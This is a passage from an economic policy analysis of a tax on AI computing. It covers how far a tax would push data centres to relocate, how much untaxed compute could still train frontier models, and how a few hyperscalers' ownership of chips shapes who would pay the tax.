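A 100-megawatt site is also too small for frontier training today. The largest data centres reached that size in mid-2024 and were about ten times larger by March 2026. The researchers expect the finances of a one-gigawatt site to be similar, because most costs rise in proportion to size. But far fewer places can supply a gigawatt quickly. Small gas turbines can power a site of a few hundred megawatts while it waits for a grid connection, but they are much harder to use at larger scales. A planned 720-megawatt data centre in Northumberland, England, is due to take nine years to become fully operational.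 Moving a frontier site could therefore involve a longer delay, which would raise the break-even tax.

### Two readings of small cost differences

In Lokshin's 85-country trade model, hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of an hour of computing, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. This gap supports two opposite conclusions about a tax.

Compute might move easily in response to a tax. A 10% tax could cancel most of a taxed country's cost advantage over an untaxed one. Training would be especially mobile. Lokshin (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, describes training as tradable worldwide, while running models for customers costs more with distance. Lokshin also calls compute the easiest traded sector to enter on cost grounds.

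*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of where the world could build data centres by 2030. It compares two ways to relieve crowded grids. Countries can build new power lines, which takes four to eight years, or companies can build data centres where power is plentiful and send the work there by fibre. The second option could bring more than 95% of the delayed capacity online in 2030 and cut construction costs by 44–47%. In the model, the best locations are Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula.

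That saving applies to buildings, cooling and power equipment, but not chips. If these non-chip items make up 20–30% of a site's capital cost, the total falls by only about 9–14%. The model includes financing risk but leaves out the security of data and energy supplies, so it estimates how much compute could move if companies trusted every location that met its other conditions.

One could instead conclude that distrust and expensive finance would keep compute where it is. When Lokshin adds a surcharge to compute bought from countries that customers do not trust, developing countries lose nearly all their potential exports to the OECD's mostly rich members. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest of the 85 potential producers but has only 5 megawatts of data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing economies, although their costs are only average. The World Bank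 considers compute highly tradable but estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

The cost of a GPU-hour varies more with financing than with electricity. If a local company pays ten percentage points more for capital than a hyperscaler from a rich country, each GPU-hour costs it $0.29 more. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers and, assuming a similar chip, nearly three times the example charge of 10 cents per H100-hour.

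These obstacles would not stop every developer. A hyperscaler that builds abroad can use its own cheap capital and pay only a premium for the country's risk. A developer that trains its own model does not need foreign customers to trust the site, though it still has to protect the model from theft and the building from attack. Distrust would also do little to slow a move from Texas to Canada or Finland.

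How readily compute would move depends on which countries are outside the coalition. If the United States taxed alone, developers could choose among several rich, stable countries, and compute would probably move fairly easily. If the allies joined, the Emirates and India would be the only untaxed countries in the Carnegie model, and trust, finance and war would matter more. Adding allies would thus reduce leakage by more than would be expected from their 10% share of the world's compute.

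### What companies did when data laws changed

The studies above are models, but *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) measured how real data centres responded to new laws. It tracked data centre openings in 158 countries and compared the years before and after a country restricted sending personal data abroad at least as strictly as the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. Such restrictions make foreign computing more costly or legally risky, which gives companies a reason to build data centres within the country.

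In most countries, data centre openings showed no measurable response to the laws. They rose by a third in economies whose industries sell mainly to final consumers, where personal data matters most. The increase was larger where electricity was cheaper. Openings of data centres for mining cryptocurrency, which the laws do not affect, did not change, so a general building boom is unlikely to explain the result.

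This evidence suggests that companies move new sites in response to the law, but only to places that already suit them. It is an imperfect guide to a tax on training, because the laws encouraged companies to build data centres near customers, whereas a tax would encourage them to build away from the taxing government. The study also counts openings rather than computing capacity, so a very large AI site counts the same as a small one.

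### Elasticities over one year and five

In the first year, suppliers outside the coalition can do little more than run their chips more of the time and install new ones a little sooner in data centers that already have power. The Carnegie model assumes that chips are in use 70% of the time. If a 10% higher price led operators to raise that to 73%, output would rise by about 4%, an elasticity of 0.4. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 allows for operators who have no spare capacity. The supply of compute for training alone could respond faster, because operators can switch chips from other work.

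Five years is long enough to approve and fill a new site in any of the ten countries, since even Germany's 42 months plus a year of expansion comes to four and a half years. The data-law study offers a rough check on how many sites companies would build. Assuming a strict law is equivalent to a price increase of 10–20%, a one-third rise in openings implies an elasticity of about 1.7 to 3.3. The lower end of the 1-to-5 range applies if distrust and finance keep sites where they are, and the upper end applies if these factors barely matter. The small margins in the Carnegie model could justify an elasticity above 5, but limited grid connections and chip supplies make that unlikely.

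The table shows the leakage these elasticities imply if customers' elasticity is 1. In the five-year columns, China keeps the elasticity of 0.5 assumed earlier, and all other outsiders have the elasticity shown.

| Coalition | After one year (0.1 to 0.5) | After five years (1) | After five years (3) | After five years (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3–12% | 19% | 37% | 49% |
| United States and allies | 2–8% | 12% | 22% | 31% |
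| United States and China | 2–8% | 15% | 35% | 47% |

Leakage would probably look minor to a government that judged the tax by its first year. By the fifth year, it would be at least 10% for every one of these coalitions, even with the lowest elasticity. The United States would lose less to leakage by joining with its allies than with China. Both coalitions cover 82% of the world's compute, but China could expand less than the allies if left outside.

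Customers would also have five years to adjust, for example by using more efficient models. If that raised their elasticity from 1 to 2, leakage for the United States and its allies would fall from 22% to 13% in the middle case. Strict chip licensing could reduce leakage more. If it held every outsider's elasticity at or below 0.5, leakage after five years would be no higher than the first-year range.

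## Checking whether the untaxed remainder could train a frontier model

A coalition can keep leakage low and still fail, because a frontier training run needs a certain amount of compute, not a certain share of the world's. If outside suppliers respond to prices as strongly as customers do, a coalition with 90% coverage would have a leakage rate of about 9%, within the 10% ceiling used earlier. But if the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, 2 million would remain outside the coalition, and a developer could train a frontier model on a small part of them.

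### How much compute one run needs

Consider a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If each has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40% of it and runs for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the cluster performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

The rate of 10¹⁵ is roughly the H100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic and half its peak for 8-bit. The earlier calculation for Grok 4 assumed 8-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak, which gets about 1.5 times as much work from each chip as the calculation here does. A developer who trains with 8-bit arithmetic may therefore need fewer chips than the figures below suggest.

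The largest training runs are now too large for this cluster. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) repeats in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*. Parekh also puts Astra's total at 50 million times that of GPT-1, which took 18 quintillion operations in 2018. That works out to 9 × 10²⁶ operations for Astra.

The number of chips supports this figure. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed here, they would need 104 days to perform 9 × 10²⁶ operations, which is a realistic length for a training run. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need

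9 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million) ≈ 290,000 H100-equivalents.

Half as many chips could do the same work in six months. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training times. The drawback of a longer run is that a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

### How much the coalitions leave outside

The 2 million H100-equivalents in the opening example would make 20 clusters of 100,000, or nearly seven clusters that could each repeat Astra's run in 90 days. The next table uses the larger world total for November 2026, about 45 million H100-equivalents.

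| Coalition | Coverage | H100-equivalents outside | Astra-sized runs they could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 12.6 million | 43 |
| United States with either its allies or China | 82% | 8.1 million | 28 |
| United States, allies and China | 92% | 3.6 million | 12 |
| A hypothetical larger coalition | 99% | 450,000 | 1 |

A coalition would have to cover more than 99.3% of frontier AI compute to leave too little for even one such run. No plausible coalition comes close, so coverage alone cannot rule out an untaxed frontier model. But the last column assumes that someone could gather all the chips outside the coalition into clusters and use them only for training. In practice, a developer needs large enough sites, chips that aren't already in use, and the skill to train a frontier model.

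### Horinger as a test of a large foreign site

Huawei's Horinger site is probably one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, which indicates how much heat a building gives off and therefore how much power its computers can use. They left out one of the campus's three zones because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two, blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's sales, allowing four months for installation, to estimate that the racks held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

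The 7% comparison assumes Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. With Epoch AI's later figure of 1,475,000, the share is 5.5%. The table shows how long each site would need to repeat the largest known training runs if it did nothing else. It includes DayOne Nusajaya, in Malaysia, which had the most compute of any site outside the United States in Epoch AI's June 2026 records.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Days to repeat Grok 4's run | Days to repeat GPT-6 Astra's run |
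|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 179 | 321 |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 103 | 185 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, April 2026 | 280,000 | 52 | 93 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,475,000 | 10 | 18 |

Horinger could match Grok 4's run in six months, but matching Astra's would take most of a year. The actual times would probably be longer, because 40% of peak is a generous assumption for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. At 20% of peak, Grok 4's run would take Horinger almost a year.

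The site is growing more slowly than its American rivals. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a fourth AI building will raise the site's capacity to 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and that a fifth will raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI's June projections put Meta's Hyperion site in the United States at 3.7 million by then.

Few other Chinese sites are as large as Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data centre hubs and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed it, VNET's site at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu. Epoch AI's June records list a fourth large site, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, at 130,000 H100-equivalents. This conflicts with Cottier and Bye's November search, so one of the two sources is probably wrong.

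DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, may get a larger site. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes plans for a site of roughly one gigawatt, partly operating from late 2027 or early 2028. If all that power went to chips, the site would have about 480,000 H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as Horinger's, or 1.2 million with chips like those at Stargate Abilene.

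If the coalition is the United States and its allies, five known sites outside it have at least 80,000 H100-equivalents each: Nusajaya, Oracle's site at Batam in Indonesia, and the three Chinese sites. Together they have about 600,000, or roughly 800,000 if Nusajaya has expanded as Epoch AI projected for October. That is at most a tenth of the 8.1 million H100-equivalents outside the coalition. The list is incomplete, but most of the untaxed compute is clearly at smaller sites.

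### Training across several sites

Small sites would not necessarily prevent a frontier training run, because a run can be split across several of them. In Epoch AI's earlier calculation for 23 linked sites, a developer with enough private fibre could spread a run over thousands of kilometres at little extra cost.

Horinger, Bayin Ulanqab and Wuhu together have about 240,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 250,000 used for Astra. If they worked as one cluster and reached 40% of peak performance, they could repeat Astra's training run in about 108 days. But at least two companies operate them, and a run that mixes different kinds of chips is harder to keep synchronised.

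China is also building the necessary networks. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data centre company Introl, describes a test network that connects 40 cities through 55,000 km of optical fibre. The network supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is weak evidence that it could train a frontier model, because efficiency depends heavily on model size and how often the sites exchange updates. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model this way.

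Buildings on the same campus may also lack a fast connection to each other. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre whether or not a network joins them, so a listed site with 300,000 H100-equivalents may need extra cabling before it can do a single large training run.

### Chips that are busy, and developers who could use them

Most chips outside the coalition are already in use. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei postponed sales abroad because it could not make enough chips for Chinese customers. Horinger itself probably serves many kinds of users.

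Demand from other users mainly makes an untaxed training run slower to arrange and more expensive, because chips already in use can still be obtained. A developer can outbid other customers, and a government can order its companies to free up chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together used less than half the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there is plenty of other work to displace.

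Lack of skill is a bigger obstacle in most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that states other than the United States and China can realistically run and control models on their own soil but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. China, which hosts about 10% of the world's compute, has capable developers, including Moonshot AI, which released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

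Another Chinese company, Meituan, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that is technically plausible. If the chips were as powerful as the Ascend 910C, they would amount to 38,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Horinger's compute.

A country without its own frontier developer can also attract one. A company that leaves the coalition to avoid the tax brings its engineers and methods, and may become less careful after the move. Malaysia's lack of a leading AI company would offer little protection if one moved there.

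### Why one run understates the need

The 290,000 H100-equivalents cover only the final training run. A developer also needs compute to test many designs on smaller models beforehand and to serve customers afterward. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, not final runs.

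These other needs can limit what a developer trains. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 partly because it lacked the time and compute for the experiments a larger model would have required.

At the end of 2025, the five leading developers each used between 615,000 (SpaceXAI) and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The 2 million H100-equivalents outside the coalition in the opening example could support three developers of SpaceXAI's size, far fewer than one might expect from the 20 clusters. If SpaceXAI's compute has since grown as fast as the world's, it now has about 1.4 million.

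An untaxed developer might need less compute if it copied published methods, skipped many of the experiments and left customers to run the model on their own chips. A realistic requirement therefore lies between 290,000 H100-equivalents, for a developer that already knows what to train, and 1.4 million, for one that competes with the leaders year after year.

### The absolute-capacity test

A coalition should therefore apply a second test beside the leakage rate. This absolute-capacity test asks whether any one developer outside could gather enough compute to train a frontier model. It has three steps:

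1. Divide the operations in the largest known run by what one H100-equivalent can do in an acceptable time. This gives the compute needed.
2. Find the largest block of compute that a single developer could command outside the coalition, including sites it could link and chips it could rent.
3. Compare the two. The coalition passes only if the block is well below the requirement.

Counting the whole remainder would overstate the compute available to train a frontier model, because no developer could use all of it. Multiplying the remainder by separate fractions for large sites, available chips and capable developers would understate the available compute, because these conditions often occur together. A leading developer is the most likely tenant of a very large site and can decide what its chips do.

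A coalition of the United States and its allies fails the test today. In April 2026, Nusajaya had nearly enough compute for an Astra-sized run, and its projected expansion to 490,000 H100-equivalents would give it more than enough. The three large Chinese sites would have nearly enough if linked. No known site outside the coalition has the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that a full competitor would need, but China as a whole has about 4.5 million, and its government could pool several companies' chips.

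The 8.1 million H100-equivalents outside this coalition could do 28 frontier runs at once, but that number could rise or fall with time. On Epoch AI's long-run trend, frontier training grows fivefold a year, twice as fast as the world's stock of compute. If both trends continue, the compute outside the coalition will grow to about 20 million H100-equivalents in a year, but the number of runs will fall to 14. However, Astra's run was only 1.8 times as large as Grok 4's, although Astra came out more than a year later. If the largest run grows by only that much in the next year and the stock of compute stays on trend, the number will rise to 39. OpenAI's plans suggest faster growth in training runs. PC Gamer reports that 400,000 GPUs are to come online for OpenAI's next models, four times as many as Astra used.

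The test also depends on whether the danger comes from the most capable models at any given time or from any model above a fixed level of capability. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) found that the largest site could do more than 20 such runs a month by December 2025. Scaling that figure by capacity, Horinger could do about four. Training a model at today's frontier will become just as easy, and better algorithms will reduce the compute needed. A coalition worried about models as capable as Astra should therefore keep the requirement at or below 290,000 H100-equivalents and expect more outside sites to meet it each year.

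That concern is realistic because a model can be dangerous without being the best. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests in which Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven.

Because this test is about large blocks of compute, the most important countries to recruit can differ from those with the largest national shares. If the United States, its allies and China formed a coalition, Nusajaya in Malaysia would be the only known outside site large enough for an Astra-sized run. Recruiting Malaysia would then be more urgent than one would expect from its small share of world compute. The Emirates will soon be just as important if Stargate UAE grows as planned.

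## Pricing risk when a few companies own most of the compute

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A US tax on all the AI chips American companies own, at home and abroad, would cover about 80% of world compute, compared with 72% for a tax on chips located in the United States. Few companies would pay the tax, and they could not avoid it by moving data centres abroad. But those companies would have a lot of influence over whether it passed. Economic theory also suggests that the best tax on firms with market power can be lower than the harm they cause, though this result may not fit an industry that is racing to expand.

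### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The table gives rounded estimates for the end of 2025. Microsoft's figure is the 71% minus the other four companies' shares.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
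| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 550,000 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.3 million | 17% |

Google leads because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI attributes almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents to TPUs, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. "Everyone else" includes dozens of other neoclouds, government-backed national projects, scientific laboratories, and companies that buy chips for their own use.

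Nvidia does not publish how many chips each customer buys, so the split among customers is based on analysts' estimates and the companies' spending. Epoch AI's newsletter put the five companies' share at about two-thirds rather than 71%. If that share and the figures for the other four companies are correct, Microsoft had about 2.6 million H100-equivalents.

These estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the world's stock of compute has more than doubled since. Some signs suggest that ownership is spreading. According to Epoch AI's methodology, Nvidia's data centre sales grew fastest among customers other than the hyperscalers in the quarter that ended in January 2026. SpaceXAI's two main sites now have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of the world total. Google's current share is harder to estimate because Broadcom, which shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in one quarter of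 2026, also planned to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceXAI has owned most of its compute, and Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division probably rely mostly on chips that their parent companies own. The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's total compute in December 2025. The last column assumes that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running.

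| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 22% of running compute, assuming chips took three months to install. If installation took six months, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running and the three companies used 30%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also gives a range of 20% to 30%. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, accounted for more than four-fifths of the three companies' total.

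Their share is probably growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. In an illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

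The companies that own compute and those that use it may also increasingly be the same. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes AI developers as becoming hyperscalers.

### Who would owe the tax

The owner would pay a tax on chips, and the developer would pay a tax on training or other use. The table applies the earlier example charge of 10 cents per H100-hour, or $876 a year per H100-equivalent, to five American sites at their late-2026 size and to the part of Stargate UAE due to open in December.

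| Site | Owes a tax on chips | Owes a tax on use | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | $1.29 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | $893 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | $717 million |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | $675 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | $674 million |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | G42 | OpenAI | $222 million |

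The company that owes the tax may not be the one that bears the cost. Oracle would try to add its $893 million tax to OpenAI's rent. If their contract fixed the price, Oracle would bear the cost until renewal, and OpenAI would have no new reason to train less in the meantime.

A flat charge on compute owners would also do little for safety, because developers decide how carefully to train and test their models. To reward caution, each owner's charge would have to depend on the safety evaluations of the developers who rent from it. Rental contracts could then pass the savings on to the developers who earned them.

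A tax on developers could also miss some compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its customers, and OpenAI shares the revenue but does not control the chips. Counting those chips would raise OpenAI's compute by about 25%, according to Epoch AI. A law that taxed use would have to specify whether Microsoft or OpenAI was the user.

Ownership of the chips is not always clear. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and Meta's Hyperion site will also have joint owners. Epoch AI assigns the chips at such sites to the technology company, but warns that its figures do not follow strict legal or financial definitions. A tax law could likewise charge whichever company controls the chips, so that a company could not avoid the tax by putting its chips in a separate legal entity.

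### Coverage when the tax follows the owner

The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI own 78% of the world's compute. The United States could tax all of these companies' compute, including the chips in their foreign data centres.

Some of the 17% that belongs to "everyone else" is American, but probably not much. About three percentage points are smuggled chips in China. Another ten or so are what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that foreign governments support and companies mostly own. These made up about 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, which is about 10% of world compute if Nvidia supplies 70% of it. That leaves three or four points for Tesla, smaller American neoclouds, research laboratories and various foreign companies. A reasonable estimate of American ownership is therefore 80%, or about 75% if the hyperscalers own only two-thirds of the world's compute.

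Nvidia's main sovereign AI customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Four of these five countries are allies, so the table assigns 9% of world compute to allied owners and 3% to owners in other countries. Chinese owners have 8%, including smuggled chips.

| Coalition | Coverage by location, late 2026 | Coverage by owner, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 80% |
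| United States and allies | 82% | 89% |
| United States and China | 82% | 88% |
| United States, allies and China | 92% | 97% |
| Every country except the United States | 28% | 20% |

An owner-based tax would make American participation even more important. It would also shift some revenue from host countries to owners' home countries, and the hosts might object. One solution is a credit for tax paid to the host. If Malaysia charged Oracle 4 cents per H100-hour at its site there, the United States would collect only the other 6 cents. Malaysia would then have a good reason to charge the full 10 cents itself, as low-tax countries do under the global minimum tax.

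Counting by user gives a much lower figure. The five leading developers used about 38% of running compute at the end of 2025. But they probably did most of the world's frontier training, so a tax on large training runs could cover most of the risky activity while leaving most chips untaxed.

### Leakage through untaxed rivals

Under an owner-based tax, Microsoft would owe the same amount for a chip in Georgia as for one in the Emirates, so moving the chip would save nothing. Leakage would happen when untaxed companies expanded in place of taxed ones. For example, a British neocloud could charge less than Oracle and win some of OpenAI's business.

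The earlier leakage formula still applies, with θ as the share of compute that taxed companies own and σ as the responsiveness of untaxed owners. If taxed companies own 80% of compute, leakage is 9% when untaxed owners respond half as strongly as customers, 17% when they respond equally strongly, and 29% when they respond twice as strongly. For an American tax based on location, leakage in the same three cases is 12%, 22% and 36%.

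The difference is probably larger in practice, because σ should also be lower when the tax depends on ownership. Microsoft and Google can avoid a location-based tax by expanding abroad with their own capital, customers and access to chips. Only other companies can escape an ownership-based tax, and many of them pay more to borrow. That extra borrowing cost per GPU-hour can exceed the example charge.

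The main weakness is that companies can transfer ownership of chips without moving them. Oracle could sell the Abilene chips to a foreign fund and rent them back, saving $893 million a year, enough to cover substantial legal costs. Stargate UAE already has a foreign owner and an American user for commercial reasons. The United States could close this route by taxing developers that use chips whose owners have not paid. OpenAI would then owe the tax on the chips it rents from G42.

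### What a small number of taxpayers makes easier

Governments often prefer to collect a tax where an industry has the fewest companies. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, calculated that the United States could tax 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting at fewer than 3,000 points, such as refineries, instead of charging every driver and household. Covering almost 90% would cost only modestly more. Compute is far more concentrated, with five taxpayers covering 71% of the world's total and seven covering 78%.

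After that, each extra percentage point would require many more taxpayers, most of them small. Metcalf and Weisbach recommend widening a tax only until the cost of collecting it exceeds the benefit. For compute, this could mean exempting owners with fewer than, say, 50,000 H100-equivalents. The threshold would have to apply to whole corporate groups so that large companies could not avoid the tax by splitting up.

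Large companies also leave several records that auditors can compare. CoreWeave, for example, publishes its revenue and power capacity. Epoch AI estimated from the power figures that CoreWeave was running about 497,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices and 80% utilisation, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, and CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion. A company that left a fifth of its chips off its tax return would have trouble explaining why its revenue and electricity use were so high.

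Even with good records, the law would need to set the date when each chip becomes taxable. CoreWeave had about 70,000 H100-equivalents it had bought but not yet installed. It would owe about $62 million a year on them under a tax on chips owned, but nothing under a tax on chips running.

A tax collected far from the harmful activity also falls on harmless uses. A carbon tax collected at refineries, for example, falls on oil that ends up in asphalt and never burns, so Metcalf and Weisbach propose a refund for it. The equivalent for compute would be a refund for chips that do no frontier work. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI compute to choose posts and advertisements for its users. At the example charge, Meta would owe about $2 billion a year on its end-2025 chips, about half of it for systems that pose little of the risk the tax targets. But those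 systems run on the same kind of chips as frontier models, so the tax office would have to inspect workloads before paying the refund.

Concentration also makes it easier to apply one rate everywhere. If all five hyperscalers pay the same charge per H100-hour, none gains an advantage over the others, and an agency can change the rate without renegotiating with thousands of companies. Metcalf and Weisbach recommend giving an expert agency at least some power to set the rate, so it can respond to new evidence about harm. That power seems even more useful for AI, where estimates of harm are much less certain than for carbon.

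### What it makes harder

At their end-2025 size, the five hyperscalers would together owe about $12.4 billion a year under the example charge, and Google alone would owe $4.4 billion. Each would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on lobbying against it. Lower risk would benefit billions of people, but few would gain enough individually to campaign for the tax.

The companies' interests would differ. A tax on all chips would be expensive for Google and Meta, which use many of theirs for advertising and search. A tax on large training runs would fall more heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. Oracle rents out most of its AI chips, so it might accept any charge it could pass on to its customers. A government could use these differences to find allies, but each company would press for an exemption that suited its own business.

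The possibility of losing a large company can also keep taxes low. *Strategic Environmental Policy and the Mobility of Firms* (Richter, Runkel and Schmidt, 2019) models countries that set emissions taxes separately while polluting firms choose where to locate. The countries still set the best taxes if pollution stays local, but their taxes are too low if it crosses borders, as the harm from an AI catastrophe would.

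Companies could not avoid an owner-based tax by moving their data centres, but they could threaten to move their headquarters. If Google alone escaped the tax, American coverage would fall from 80% to 55%, and leakage would rise from 17% to 31% when untaxed owners and customers are equally responsive. American tax law already limits such moves. In most cases, a company that relocates its headquarters remains American for tax purposes if its former shareholders still own at least 80% of it. An AI risk tax could use the same test.

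Governments also depend on these companies as suppliers. In 2022 the US Department of Defense split a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five hyperscalers. The companies also matter to economic growth. Klein found that American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings equalled 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Not all of that investment is for AI, but a government might well hesitate to tax the industry behind the increase.

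### If the companies set the charge themselves

The hyperscalers could, in principle, price risk without waiting for a government. If all five added 10 cents per H100-hour to the price of frontier training and paid the money into a safety fund, the charge would apply in every country where they operate.

One company acting alone would accomplish much less. If only Google charged for risk, the leakage formula with σ equal to δ gives 43%, compared with 22% if all five companies did. Real leakage could be far higher, because customers can often switch cloud companies more easily than a country can build data centres. If untaxed suppliers were five times as responsive as customers, leakage would be 79% for Google alone and 59% for all five.

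Members would also be tempted to cheat. Amazon could charge Anthropic the full 10 cents and give it an equal discount on data storage. The other companies would struggle to detect this without seeing each other's contracts, and sharing contracts would make it easier to fix other prices too.

Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. In the United States, an agreement among competitors to fix part of their prices is normally illegal, whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. European law is somewhat more flexible and can permit an agreement that restricts competition if the restriction is necessary for a wider benefit and consumers receive a fair share of it.

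Regulators would have good reason to be suspicious of a common charge on rented compute. Google rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind. The charge would raise Anthropic's costs, but Google would be paying itself for the chips DeepMind uses, unless the agreement required it to pay into the fund for those chips too. If the companies kept the money, the charge would be an ordinary price increase, even if they called it a safety measure.

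The companies could avoid most of these problems by asking a government to impose the charge. American law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for a measure that would raise their prices. Public officials would then set the rate, check the payments and decide how to spend the revenue. Each company could also adopt its own internal price on risk, as some companies do for carbon, without coordinating with its competitors.

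### Why market power can call for a lower tax

A firm with market power can raise its price by selling less. A polluting monopolist therefore already produces less than a competitive industry would, and the economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a corrective tax equal to the full harm may cut its output too far. *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly* (Barnett, 1980) gives a formula for the best tax in this case.

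A similar formula works for N equal firms that sell the same service, if each assumes that its rivals' output will not change. Let c be the cost of producing one more unit, d the harm it causes and P the price. Output is best for society when the price covers both the cost and the harm:

P = c + d.

Each firm stops short of that if it pays the full harm as a tax. Selling one more unit slightly lowers the price of everything else the firm sells, so it gains less than P. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, the firm gains P − P/(N·ε). With a tax of t per unit, it expands until

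P − P/(N·ε) = c + t.

Replacing c with P − d gives the best tax:

t = d − P/(N·ε).

With a harm of $2, a price of $10, five firms and an elasticity of 1.5,

t = 2 − 10/(5 × 1.5) ≈ $0.67.

The firms already hold back as much as if they faced a tax of $1.33, so the government needs to add only 67 cents. The next table keeps the harm and price the same but varies the number of firms and the elasticity, with subsidies shown as negative taxes.

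| Number of equal firms | Best tax if ε = 1.5 | Best tax if ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$4.67 | −$1.33 |
| 2 | −$1.33 | $0.33 |
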